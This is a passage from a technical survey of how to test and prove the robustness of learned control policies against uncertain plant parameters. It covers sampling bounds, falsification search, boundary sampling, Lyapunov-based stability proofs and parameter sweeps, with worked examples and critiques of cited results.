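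However, the bound covers only the share of failures under the distribution the tester sampled, not the worst case. If one plant in 100,000 is unstable, 13,809 draws will miss it 87% of the time. With many parameters, a dangerous region can be far smaller than that. Suppose a loop with twelve parameters fails only when every parameter is in the tenth of its range nearest one particular end. That region fills one part in $10^{12}$ of the box. Random draws would practically never hit it, but testing the box's 4,096 corners would find it.

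The choice of distribution also matters. If $b$ has a triangular distribution over the same range, peaking at the nominal value of 1, only about 0.003% of draws are unstable instead of 0.4%. The same policy would then pass all 13,809 tests 64% of the time, even though the parameter set has not changed.

The bound also covers only the failures that the test can detect. Suppose each run starts at $x = 1$ without noise, and counts as a failure if the deviation exceeds 10. Even the most unstable plant in the range, at $b = 0.16$, takes 577 steps to fail. If each run lasts 500 steps, all 13,809 pass, and the tester wrongly concludes that fewer than 0.1% of the plants are unstable. Runs of 1,000 steps still miss more than half of the unstable plants. Without noise, it would be better to check whether the deviation grew at all between the start and the end of the run, which detects every unstable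 plant in the range.

### Grids and guided search

Random draws ignore what earlier runs have revealed. The table compares them with the main alternatives.

| Method | Next plant to test | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | the next point at fixed spacing | few parameters | cost grows exponentially with the number of parameters |
| Random draws | an independent draw | a distribution over plants | very rare failures |
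| Evolutionary search | a variation on the worst plants so far | a score that worsens towards failure | flat or noisy scores, several separate bad regions |
| Bayesian optimisation | the plant that a fitted model of the score favours | a smooth score and few parameters | abrupt changes in the score, wrong model assumptions |
| Boundary sampling | a plant from a region with mixed results | both passes and failures in a first round | failures too rare for the first round to find |

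A grid includes the ends of each range, so its first point in the example is $b = 0.16$, which is unstable. But a grid with ten values for each of eight parameters needs 100 million runs. At 1.6 seconds a run, the average in a robot-arm study described below, that would take about five years.

Evolutionary search starts with a group of plants, keeps those on which the policy did worst, and produces new ones by perturbing or combining them. A popular version, CMA-ES, draws plants from a Gaussian distribution and shifts the distribution's centre and shape towards the plants on which the policy did worst. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the policy's score on untested plants and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests a plant whose predicted score is bad or very uncertain. Fitting the model takes extra computation, which is worthwhile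 when each simulation is slow.

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) compares several search methods on a simulated car. A neural network steered the car along a winding track, using images from a forward-facing sensor to avoid obstacles. Each method searched for an obstacle layout that would make the car fail. The searches varied the surroundings instead of plant parameters, but the same algorithms apply to both. The table gives averages over 20 searches per method.

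| Method | Layouts tested until a failure | Calls to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draws | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm (evolutionary) | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Meta-planning, no prior knowledge | 135 | 7,192 |
| Meta-planning, best version | 89 | 4,524 |

The differences between the first three methods are less certain than they look. The number of random draws before a first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so random testing's average of 182 has a standard error of about 41. The genetic algorithm's 194 is therefore indistinguishable from random testing, and some of Bayesian optimisation's lead could be luck. Bayesian optimisation also needed more preparation, because Elimelech and colleagues had to fix the number of obstacles in advance and find coordinates in which the allowed positions form a box.

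Meta-planning, their own method, builds a tree of layouts, each a modification of an earlier one, and simulates only the part of the run after the change first affects the sensor readings. Much of the saving in computation comes from these partial simulations. They would not help with plant parameters, because a different mass or friction changes the run from the first step.

The choice of optimiser hardly mattered in another comparison. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) searched for manoeuvres by a second ship that would make a learned ship controller break the traffic rules. They used CMA-ES, particle swarm and simulated annealing, and trained policies on the scenarios each optimiser found. On difficult test scenarios, the resulting policies followed the rules in 72% to 73% of encounters, compared with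 36% for a policy trained on random scenarios.

### Flat, noisy and badly scaled scores

If a guided search scores plants only as pass or fail, all stable plants get the same score, so the search can find its first failure only by chance. Falsification tools therefore often use a robustness score, which measures how far a run could change before it would violate the requirement.

Even a continuous score can be nearly flat far from the stability limit. In the one-state example, lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.9 raises the long-run variance of $x$ by only 9%. An estimate of that variance from a single noisy 200-step run has a standard error of about 13%, so an algorithm that compares one run at each value will misidentify the worse plant about a third of the time. Longer runs help, and so does using the same noise sequence for both plants, which cancels much of the random error.

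A search that follows the score uphill can also miss the worst plant. Suppose $b$ ranges from 0.16 to 3.4. The variance is lowest at $b = 1.83$ and rises in both directions, so a local search that starts at $b = 2$ moves towards 3.4, where the variance is 8.6, and misses the instability at the other end of the range. Restarting from several points reduces this risk.

When a test has several requirements, differences in scale can hide a failure. Suppose a controller balancing a pole on a cart fails if the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians or the cart moves more than 2 metres from the centre. If the score is the smaller of the two remaining margins, in radians and metres, the tilt almost always determines it, and the cart's drift affects it only within 20 centimetres of the limit. Müller and colleagues avoid this by converting every margin into time. They divide distances by a ship's maximum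 speed and angles by its maximum turning rate, which gives roughly the time needed to reach a violation.

### Sampling near the failure boundary

Once a tester has seen both passes and failures, the most informative further runs use parameter values between those that passed and those that failed. Kim (2026) used this idea in *ROBOGATE* to test simulated robot arms that pick up objects and put them down. The parameters included the object's mass, friction, size and centre of mass, and errors in the arm's joint positions.

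The first stage consisted of 20,000 runs, half on a Franka Panda arm and half on a UR5e. Kim chose their parameter values by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. For the second stage, Kim split each range into ten bins, kept those with success rates between 30% and 70%, and did 10,000 more runs on the Franka within the remaining ranges. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

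The Franka succeeded in 33% of the first-stage runs and 64% of the second-stage runs. Kim then fitted a logistic regression that predicts failure from the parameters. Adding the second-stage data raised the probability that this model assigns a higher risk to a random failed run than to a random successful one from 0.754 to 0.780, a small improvement for twice as much data. It's unclear whether the focus on the boundary caused the improvement, because Kim didn't compare it with 10,000 additional uniform runs.

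The fitted boundary may be more useful than the improvement in prediction. For an object of mass $m$ in kilograms, the arm needs a friction coefficient of at least

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

to succeed half the time. This is 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the latter, which doesn't match the formula.) Above about 1.4 kg, the required friction exceeds 1.2, the highest value tested. A separate limit on each parameter could not express this trade-off. But a 50% success rate is a poor standard for deployment, and by the same fit, no combination of mass and friction in the tested range would reach 95%.

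The arms in these runs used a scripted controller. Kim also tested seven learned models on a separate set of 68 scenarios. The learned models failed every time, while the scripted controller always succeeded. One of the learned models had succeeded in 97.65% of its tests in a different simulator. Kim attributes the gap to differences in rendering, contact physics and objects. A parameter search in the simulator where that model did well could have missed all of these. Boundary sampling would not have helped in the simulator where the models failed either, because they never succeeded there and so had no boundary between success and failure to sample.

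### Searching for avoidable failures

A search for the lowest reward can end at a plant that no policy could handle. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) search for high regret instead. Their system, REGUARD, tests learned policies that manage computer networks, for example by deciding how fast to send data or which server should handle a job. The plant is the network, and a scenario $e$ is a sequence of conditions such as bandwidth, packet loss and delay.

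REGUARD has two levels. In the outer level, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the conditions one interval at a time. In the inner level, the policy under test, $\pi$, and a set $\Pi$ of reference policies all run under these conditions. For data transmission, the references are three standard algorithms. The outer agent's reward is the estimated regret

$$\hat R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

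where $J$ is now the total reward, so higher is better. The best possible policy does at least as well as the best reference, so $\hat R(e)$ is a lower bound on the true regret.

Hè and colleagues also prove that the regret of the scenario found is within $\varepsilon + \delta$ of the worst possible regret. Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the outer search falls short of the best scenario for its own objective, and $\delta$ is how far the best reference falls short of the optimal policy in the true worst case. A tester usually knows neither number, which limits the bound's usefulness. If the search misses the worst scenario, $\varepsilon$ is large, but the tester can't tell that from the search results.

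The failures that REGUARD found were still severe. Sage, a learned policy for data transmission, did 63.8% worse than the best reference, compared with 1.7% under ordinary conditions. For Park, which assigns jobs to servers, the gap was 43.5% instead of 0.3%. In the scenarios REGUARD found, Park sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of Park's decisions.

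Random testing again did surprisingly well. It was REGUARD's strongest competitor on two of the three policies tested, ahead of a method that learned to predict failures and another that searched directly for poor performance. REGUARD found a gap 1.6 times as large as random testing did on Sage, and about six times as large as the best competitor did on Park.

REGUARD also uses the failures to correct the policy. It compares the policy's actions with those of the best reference and derives simple rules that adjust the action in risky states. Hè and colleagues then repeated the search on the corrected policy in case it had other weaknesses. After three rounds of search and correction, the gap on Sage fell from 63.8% to 3.8%. This is good evidence that the rules removed the failures this search can find, but a different search might find others.

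### Alternating training with verification

A developer can also retrain a policy on its failures instead of adding rules to the finished policy. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) alternates between training a policy and testing it statistically. It first trains the policy on a small set of scenarios using an evolution strategy, which perturbs the network's weights at random and moves them in the directions that gave better results. It then tests the policy on new random scenarios, adds any that the policy fails to the training set, and repeats the process. If enough runs pass without a failure, it certifies with 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. By the formula above, 459 passes would be enough, but the *SMC-ES* test requires well over 1,000.

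Curcio and colleagues applied the same test to 25 publicly available policies for simulated walking robots, checking only whether the robot stayed out of unsafe states such as a fall. Nineteen failed. One bad run is enough to fail the test, so some of the 19 may fail only rarely. For example, a policy that falls in one run out of 1,000 has a 63% chance of failing a 1,000-run test. But most of these policies did not qualify for even a 1% guarantee.

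Their own method produced a policy that passed on every task, with rewards comparable to those of leading reinforcement-learning algorithms. But it required a lot of computation. Training the humanoid robot took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 10,900 core-hours, while the reinforcement-learning algorithms needed 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card.

Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. Each test has up to a 1% chance of passing a policy that fails too often, so the chance that a bad policy passes at least once in ten attempts can approach 10%. By the formula, requiring 688 passes instead of 459 on each attempt keeps that chance below 1%.

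The scenarios in SMC-ES vary the starting state and the noise but keep the plant's parameters fixed, so the certificate doesn't cover a heavier robot or a weaker motor. The same procedure would work if each scenario also included randomly drawn plant parameters. IWOCS, a training method covered later, searches over plant parameters between rounds of training.

The follow-up paper *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) also enlarges the region that the certificate covers. The method begins with an ellipsoid of starting states that a simple linear controller can provably handle, according to a linear model. It then stretches one axis at a time, retrains the policy, and keeps the larger region if the policy passes the test again. The final region had 6.14 times the original volume for a pole on a cart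 and 224 times for a quadrotor. The axes became about 57% longer on average in both cases, but the quadrotor's volume grew more because it has twelve states and the cart-pole has four.

For comparison, they trained four kinds of reinforcement-learning policy with domain randomization. All of them reached similar, stable rewards in training, so a developer could not have seen from the training curves that the policies would violate a safety limit. Within the original region, the cart-pole policies did so in 2.6% to 13.7% of scenarios, and the quadrotor policies in 5.3% to 47.6%.

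One policy that passed the simulation test for the original cart-pole region failed to stabilise the pole on hardware. A policy trained with added noise succeeded at the same stage, as did the policies from the final, larger region. Applying the same growing procedure to a box of plant parameters around the nominal plant would give a statistical version of the parametric safety margin that Crespo and colleagues calculate by optimisation.

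### Measuring margins without a model

A tester can measure a policy's gain margin by multiplying every action by a factor, or its delay margin by delaying every measurement. Neither test requires changing the plant, so both work on real hardware.

Bisection finds the stability limit quickly. The tester starts with one value at which the loop is stable and another at which it is not, tries a value halfway between them, keeps the half where the loop changes from stable to unstable, and repeats. Finding the limit among 1,000 candidate values takes about ten experiments, or a few times as many if each has to be repeated because of noise.

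The pass criterion determines the direction of the error. The table compares two possible criteria for the one-state example at $b = 1$, using 200-step runs that start at $x = 1$ without noise.

| Criterion for a pass | Lower gain limit | Upper gain limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation stays below 10 | 0.147 | 3.52 |
| Deviation ends below 0.1 | 0.186 | 3.48 |
| True stability limits | 0.167 | 3.50 |

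The first criterion overestimates the margin because it passes loops that diverge slowly. The second underestimates it because it fails loops that converge slowly, which is the safer error. Both are less accurate at the lower limit, where a given change in gain has a proportionally larger effect.

*Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* tested this on a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motor-driven horizontal arm and has to be balanced upright. A run passed if the arm stayed within 8 degrees of its target and the pendulum within 4 degrees during the final second of a five-second run. A gain or delay counted as tolerable only if five runs passed. Longer simulations then showed that some controllers with good margins had only appeared stable.

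Training for the measured margins reduced failures on the real pendulum. The researchers trained five linear controllers in simulation for performance alone, five for performance and delay margin, and five for performance and tolerance of reduced gain (gain margin). On the hardware, the first group failed in 80% of runs, the second in 32% and the third in none. With 2 grams added to the pendulum, the failure rates were 100%, 84% and 0%. The gain margin may have worked better because its estimates were less noisy. The experiment used one small plant and controllers with four adjustable weights, so the ranking of the two margins may not hold elsewhere.

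Gain and delay errors can be more dangerous together than separately, so a tester should also repeat the gain experiment with a delay in place. Bisection reliably finds the nearest limit only if the loop changes from stable to unstable just once between the two starting values. Some loops become stable again at a larger gain or delay, and bisection may then find a more distant limit.

Multiplying the action by a factor can simulate a weaker or stronger actuator, but not a longer pendulum or a heavier payload. In a simulator, the tester can instead change the plant parameters along a straight line from their nominal values, in any direction, and use bisection to find the distance at which the controller fails. With several parameters, the difficulty is choosing the direction. The shortest distance found is only an upper bound on the margin, because an untested direction may have a shorter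 one.

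## Proving stability for every plant in the set

A search can only shrink the estimated margin, by finding a failure closer to the nominal plant. A proof gives a lower bound on the margin. If it covers a box of plants, the policy stabilises every plant in the box, including the ones nobody simulated. The 13,809 passing runs in the earlier example put an upper limit of 0.1% on the share of failing plants. A proof for the same box would reduce that limit to zero, but it would apply to the real machine only if the machine behaves like one of the modelled plants.

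The usual certificate is a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Let $f(x, \pi(x), \theta)$ be the next state of a plant with parameters $\theta$ under policy $\pi$. The proof has to show that

$$V\big(f(x, \pi(x), \theta)\big) < V(x)$$

for every $\theta$ in the parameter set and every state $x$, other than the equilibrium, in a bounded region $V(x) \leq \rho$. No trajectory can leave this region, because every step lowers $V$, and all trajectories inside it converge to the equilibrium. The region therefore lies within the region of attraction of every plant in the set.

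The inequality concerns a single step, so the check does not depend on the length of a run. In the one-state example with $V = x^2$, the inequality fails at $b = 0.165$, where deviations grow by only 0.1% a step and a 200-step simulation would show little sign of instability.

The inequality is difficult to check because it must hold at infinitely many states and plants. For linear loops, the upper bound on the structured singular value can be used to check them all. For neural-network policies, the proof must either replace the network with simple bounds or check the network itself over small boxes.

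### Replacing the network with quadratic inequalities

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) takes the first approach. It treats each activation function as an unknown function that lies between two straight lines. The single-neuron policy $u = -0.6\tanh(x)$ illustrates the steps. It closely matches the linear policy $u = -0.6x$ near zero, but its output always stays between $-0.6$ and $0.6$.

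For $x$ between −1.9 and 1.9, $\tanh(x)$ lies between the lines $0.5x$ and $x$. If $w$ is the neuron's output, this means that

$$(w - 0.5x)(x - w) \geq 0$$

At $b = 1$ the next state is $1.1x - 0.6w$. To show that $V = x^2$ decreases, we look for a weight $\lambda \geq 0$ such that

$$(1.1x - 0.6w)^2 - x^2 + \lambda\,(w - 0.5x)(x - w) < 0$$

for all $x$ and $w$ that are not both zero. The last term is never negative for the real neuron, so if the whole sum is negative, $V$ must have decreased. The left side is a quadratic function of $x$ and $w$, so the condition is a matrix inequality:

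$$\begin{pmatrix}0.21 - 0.5\lambda & 0.75\lambda - 0.66\\ 0.75\lambda - 0.66 & 0.36 - \lambda\end{pmatrix} \prec 0$$

It holds for $\lambda = 1$, which proves that every run starting within 1.9 of zero converges.

Plant uncertainty enters the same way. If $b$ can be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25, the plant receives an extra input $q = (b-1)u$, which satisfies $q^2 \leq 0.0225\,w^2$. The condition becomes

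$$(1.1x - 0.6w + q)^2 - x^2 + \lambda\,(w - 0.5x)(x - w) + \eta\,(0.0225\,w^2 - q^2) < 0$$

and $\lambda = 1.5$ with $\eta = 6$ satisfies it. Lowering the slope of the lower line from 0.5 towards 2/9 extends the proof to starting states of almost 4.5. That is the best possible result, because a run that starts beyond 4.5 really does diverge at $b = 0.75$.

For a larger network, $V$ is $x^\top P x$, and the unknowns are the matrix $P$ and one weight per neuron. A solver can find them reliably because the problem is convex. Yin and colleagues first assume a range for the inputs to the first layer. They carry it through the network to get a range for every neuron, which determines the two lines for that neuron. A second matrix inequality keeps the certified ellipsoid of states inside the assumed range. A wider range allows a larger ellipsoid but makes the lines looser, so they try several ranges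 and keep the best.

The method was applied to a pendulum and to the steering of a car at 28 metres per second. Both policies were trained networks with two layers of 32 neurons each. The car's actuator had an unknown linear error of up to 10% of the steering command at any frequency. The method proved the car stable under all such errors when it started from any state inside an ellipsoid.

### Where the bounds lose information

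The bounds cost nothing in the one-neuron example, but with two neurons they can make a proof impossible. Consider the policy

$$u = -0.6\,\big(\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)\big)$$

This network has two ReLU neurons and equals $-0.6x$ exactly, so the loop is stable for every $b$ between 1/6 and 3.5. A ReLU neuron lies between a line of slope 0 and a line of slope 1, and narrowing the range around zero doesn't tighten these lines. The inequalities therefore allow both neurons to output zero at once, which would make the control input zero and let $x$ grow by 10% a step. No choice of weights on the inequalities can then complete the proof.

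The real neurons are never both zero unless $x$ is zero, but separate bounds on each neuron omit this fact. To recover some of the lost information, Yin and colleagues added constraints that relate each neuron's input and output at one time step to those at the next. On the car, this increased the volume of the certified ellipsoid by about 85%. (They report a 3.4-fold rise in a determinant, and the volume is proportional to its square root.) The constraints add one state per neuron, which enlarges $P$ from a 4-by-4 matrix to at least 68 by 68.

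The plant's own nonlinearities cause similar losses. Yin and colleagues know the exact formula for gravity's pull on the pendulum, but they replace both its sine and the torque limit with bounds. The proof then has to cover every plant that fits those bounds, including many that don't exist.

A quadratic $V$ also restricts the certified region to an ellipsoid, whatever the shape of the true region of attraction. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, argue that traditional methods certify small regions largely because they use such fixed forms for $V$. A neural network can represent a more flexible $V$, but the matrix inequality no longer applies, and checking the result takes much more computation.

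### Checking the network box by box

The second approach keeps the exact formulas for the plant and the policy, and uses branch and bound to check that $V$ decreases. A program calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the decrease over a box of states and plants. If the bound is positive, the program has proved the inequality for the entire box. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again.

Take the policy $u = -0.6\tanh(x)$ again, with $b$ from 0.75 to 1.25 and $x$ from 1 to 4. The next state is always positive, and each step reduces $x$ by

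$$0.6\,b\tanh(x) - 0.1\,x$$

The first term is at least 0.343 over this box and the second is at most 0.4, so the lower bound on their difference is −0.057, which is inconclusive. Splitting the box at $x = 2.5$ gives lower bounds of 0.093 and 0.044. Both are positive, so these two short calculations prove that the difference is positive for every state and gain in the box.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) applies this approach to a pendulum whose actuator gain can be anywhere in [0.75, 1.25]. The policy is a small recurrent network with eight neurons and two internal states. $V$ is a quadratic function multiplied by a correction from another network, and the correction can raise or lower the function's value by up to 25%.

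Training adjusts the policy and $V$ together. Each round starts from random states and gains, follows the gradient to the points where the inequality fails worst, and changes the weights to reduce the violations. Another term in the training objective rewards a larger region. When the search finds no more violations, the algorithm enlarges the box of states and continues.

The proof comes after training, when Junnarkar and colleagues freeze the weights and run α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound program for neural networks, to find the largest $\rho$ for which it can prove the inequality. The table gives the area of the certified region in terms of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity.

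| Proof method | Policy | Certified area (rad·rad/s) | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | initial | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Branch and bound, same $V$ | initial | 6.0 | 21 |
| Branch and bound, trained $V$ | initial | 7.1 | 106 |
| Branch and bound, trained $V$ | retrained | 8.1 | 115 |

The first two rows use the same policy, plants and $V$ and differ only in the proof method, but the certified area is 7.6 times as large in the second. Someone who had only the first result might have concluded that the policy was fragile over most of the larger region. Training $V$ with the policy fixed added another 17%. Only the last step, from 7.1 to 8.1, involved a different policy, and that increase doesn't show that the new policy's true region of attraction is larger.

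These areas are also somewhat generous because they include any combination of angle and velocity that the proof covers for at least one setting of the policy's two internal states, even if the policy starts at a different setting.

In a second experiment, which replaced the uncertain gain with a disturbance, the gradient search after training found no violation up to an area of 13.1. α,β-CROWN certified an area of 12.5, only slightly less. Enlarging the certified region would therefore have depended more on improving $V$ or the policy than on improving the verifier.

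### Corners again, and the cost of dimension

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, speed up branch and bound by limiting how quickly the networks can change. If a function changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, its value at the centre of a box bounds its value everywhere in the box:

$$\Phi(x) \geq \Phi(x_m) - K r$$

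where $x_m$ is the centre and $r$ the distance from there to a corner. Wei and colleagues also derive limits on the networks' curvature, which give tighter bounds and so require fewer splits.

They tested the method with disturbances and describe an extension to uncertain parameters. If the dynamics are affine in the parameters and the parameter set is a convex polytope, such as a box, checking the corners of the set at each state is enough. Otherwise the program has to split the parameter ranges as well as the state ranges.

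This corner check is sound because the same $V$ has to decrease at every corner. In continuous time, the rate of change of $V$ is its gradient multiplied by the plant's velocity, so for any shape of $V$ it is affine in the parameters whenever the velocity is. In discrete time, the earlier argument for a quadratic $V$ relied on its convexity. A neural $V$ may not be convex, so the proof generally requires searching inside the parameter set, even when the dynamics are affine.

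Each state or parameter adds a dimension to the search. The table shows how long Wei and colleagues needed to verify that $V$ decreases, using one graphics card and a two-layer network for $V$.

| Plant | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 8 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

The trend matches the theoretical result that the worst-case number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension, although the plants differ in more than their number of states. For a plant like the robot arm, also searching over a dozen uncertain parameters would be infeasible unless the dynamics allowed a corner check.

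### Parameters that stay fixed, drift or jump

Finding a single $V$ for the whole set proves more than many applications need. Junnarkar and colleagues bound the gain error separately at each time step, so their proof also covers an actuator whose gain jumps between 0.75 and 1.25 at every step. A constant error, such as that of an actuator manufactured 20% too weak, is a much easier case.

The stronger requirement can make a proof impossible. In the earlier switching example, each plant is stable if it stays fixed, but alternating between the two makes deviations grow. A function $V$ that decreased under both matrices would also decrease when the system alternates between them. That would contradict the growing deviations, so no such function exists, whether represented by a neural network or not.

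One solution is to let the certificate depend on the parameters. For fixed parameters, $V(x, \theta)$ can then be a different function of the state for each plant. If $\theta$ drifts, $V$ also changes because of the drift, and in continuous time its rate of change is

$$\dot V = \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\,\dot x + \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta}\,\dot\theta$$

The faster the parameters can change, the larger the second term can become. Since $\dot V$ is affine in $\dot\theta$, only the corners of the allowed range of $\dot\theta$ need checking.

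In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) train such a function together with a policy that also receives the current parameters. Their pendulum's actuator effectiveness can range from 0.2 to 1 and change by up to 0.1 per second. A controller that receives the parameters has an advantage over a fixed policy, but it needs an accurate measurement or estimate of them while it runs.

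Niloy and colleagues did not prove stability for every plant in the set. The certified region would contain the states for which $V(x, \theta) \leq \rho$ at every $\theta$. Existing verifiers don't directly support the maximum over $\theta$ in this condition, so the team tested the inequality with a gradient search instead. About 1% of a million adversarial samples violated it. The team also ran simulations from a million starting states in the estimated region, and all converged.

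By the sampling formula, a million passing runs give 99% confidence that at most about 5 in a million starting states fail. But every run used the same smooth parameter trajectory, so the figure doesn't cover other ways the actuator might change. Results were similar for a quadrotor with six states and three varying disturbance forces, again with a single trajectory for the forces.

### Distance from a trusted loop

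A Lyapunov proof shows that the state eventually returns to equilibrium, but the state may overshoot badly on the way. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) instead bounds how far the output $y$ can depart from $\hat y$, the output of a reference loop. The reference loop is a linear plant with a conventional controller that engineers already trust, and both loops start from the same state.

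The method analyses the difference between the two loops. Part of this difference arises because the network and the reference controller give different outputs in the same state. The rest arises because the two loops are in different states. The mean value theorem expresses the second part as the network's slope at some intermediate point multiplied by the difference in state. Zenati and Aouf treat this slope as a varying parameter and bound the remaining terms and the plant uncertainty with quadratic constraints. A matrix inequality then gives a number $\gamma$ such that

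$$\|y - \hat y\|_2 < \gamma\,\sqrt{\|d\|_2^2 + \|\hat x\|_2^2}$$

where $d$ is the command signal, $\hat x$ the state of the reference loop, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ the square root of a signal's squared magnitude integrated over time. A second inequality bounds the largest deviation at any one moment.

For a robot arm with one joint, they report $\gamma = 0.040$, which would limit the total deviation to 4% of the combined size of the command and the reference signal. But the only plant uncertainty in this example represents the known difference between an angle and its sine, so the figure doesn't cover an arm with a different mass or length.

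The published numbers are also inconsistent. The slopes Zenati and Aouf print imply that, near rest, the network pushes the arm away with a torque of about 11.2 times its angle, while gravity pulls it back with a torque of only 10 times its angle. The arm would then be unstable at rest, and no finite $\gamma$ could exist. Unless those slopes are in different units, the 0.040 can't be right.

### What a successful proof covers

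A stability proof covers only the modelled plants, so it may not hold for a real system with dynamics the model leaves out. In the one-state example, $V = x^2$ proves that $u = -0.6x$ stabilizes the plant for every $b$ from 0.5 to 1.5. If the real loop has a delay of two time steps, it is unstable even at $b = 1$. The proof doesn't cover this case because no plant in the set has a delay.

An engineer who suspects delays or unmodelled dynamics can represent them with quadratic constraints. Wei and colleagues suggest another approach, which treats the error in the modelled dynamics as a disturbance if that error has a known bound at every state. If the bound holds with 95% confidence, so does the stability proof, and finding a trustworthy bound is a separate problem.

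Most branch-and-bound proofs also exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In the one-state example, the guaranteed decrease over a box from $x = 0$ to $x = c$ is $0 - 0.1c$. This is negative however small $c$ is, so splitting the box further cannot complete the proof. Junnarkar and colleagues exclude a ball with a radius of about 0.03. A local analysis, for example with a linear model, can cover the excluded region if every plant has the same equilibrium.

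Plants in the set often have different equilibria, as Kim's pendulum showed. Yin and colleagues assume that the uncertainty doesn't move the equilibrium, and they trained their networks without bias terms so that the torque is zero when the pendulum is upright. A policy trained in the ordinary way would usually violate this assumption when the mass changed.

A proof can also show convergence to a small set of states instead of a single point. Serry and colleagues define the target as a set that the state cannot leave under any allowed uncertainty, so the equilibrium can move within it. For a pendulum under a constantly changing torque, Wei and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 0.3, or about 17 degrees of tilt, and prove that the pendulum ends up in a neighbourhood of the upright position, where it may keep moving.

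### When a proof fails

Wei and colleagues' program returns success, failure or unknown. "Unknown" means that it reached its limit on splitting before it could decide. "Failure" means that it proved that the inequality is violated, but this doesn't show that the policy is unstable.

For example, the first of the two switching matrices maps the state $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$, so $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ rises from 1 to 4.25. This violates the inequality, even though the loop has a spectral radius of 0.5 and so every trajectory converges to zero. The deviation grows for one step and then shrinks, and a different $V$ would decrease at every step.

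A failed matrix inequality is even weaker evidence of fragility, since it doesn't identify a state at which $V$ increases. The inequality may fail because the bounds are too loose, as with the two ReLU neurons, or because the method requires a single $V$ for parameters that never change in practice. Trying a tighter method on the same policy can distinguish these causes from real fragility.

The violations a verifier finds are still useful starting points for simulation. Each one consists of a plant and a state, so a tester can simulate that plant from that state and see whether the run diverges. If it does, the policy has failed on a plant in the set. If the run converges, the tester can retrain $V$ with that point included and try the proof again.

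## What parameter sweeps have measured

When a policy has no stability proof, the usual evidence of robustness is a parameter sweep. A researcher freezes the trained policy, runs it on plants with different parameters, and records how well it does on each. Sweeps are easy to run and work with any simulator, but the result depends on which plants the researcher includes, how long the runs last, and what the score measures.

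### Unstable inside the training range

Barbara and colleagues found an unstable policy in a sweep on a linear model of a 10-metre pole balanced on a 1 kg cart. The pole's mass ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. They began with an LQG controller designed for a 0.2 kg pole and tuned its Kalman filter to keep the loop stable over the whole range. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, then learned a correction to this controller's output. Each training batch contained 64 random masses from the range, so the sweep stayed within the training distribution.

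When the trained policy ran for eight times the training horizon at pole masses across the range, it did well at most masses but was unstable at small ones. With a light pole, its trajectory stayed close to that of a stable policy throughout the training horizon and then diverged. The base controller stabilised every plant in the range, so the learned correction must have caused the instability, which barely showed in the training cost.

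It isn't obvious why light poles should be harder. In the textbook model, with the pole's mass at its tip, a small tilt grows at the rate

$$\sqrt{\frac{(M+m)\,g}{M\,l}}$$

where $M$ is the cart's mass, $m$ the pole's mass and $l$ its length. This rate is only 9% higher for the heaviest pole than for the lightest, so the lightest pole actually falls most slowly. The pole's push on the cart changes far more, by a factor of 2.5, because it is proportional to $m$. A policy that infers the pole's motion partly from the cart's would get the weakest signal from the lightest pole. This may be the explanation, but the experiment didn't test it.

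Another learned policy, which used the Youla parameterization, was stable on the same plants across the full range of masses. It limited the network's gain to keep the loop stable despite the uncertain mass. It performed very nearly the same as a time-invariant LQG controller designed with the mass known. An LQG controller designed only for 0.2 kg performed worse. So did a Youla policy with a linear learned component, which suggests that the nonlinear network had learned to adapt to the mass during a run.

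Barbara and colleagues also trained networks without a base controller, from many random initialisations. The networks did not reliably converge to stabilising policies, and the best LSTM among them was again unstable beyond the training horizon. The researchers note that longer training or further tuning might have fixed this.

### Outside the training range

Most sweeps instead measure how quickly performance falls once the plant leaves the training range. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, tested their training method, RAPO, on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They scaled the robot's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal in steps of 0.1. They counted values from 0.8 to 1.2 as inside the training range and used five random seeds for each setting.

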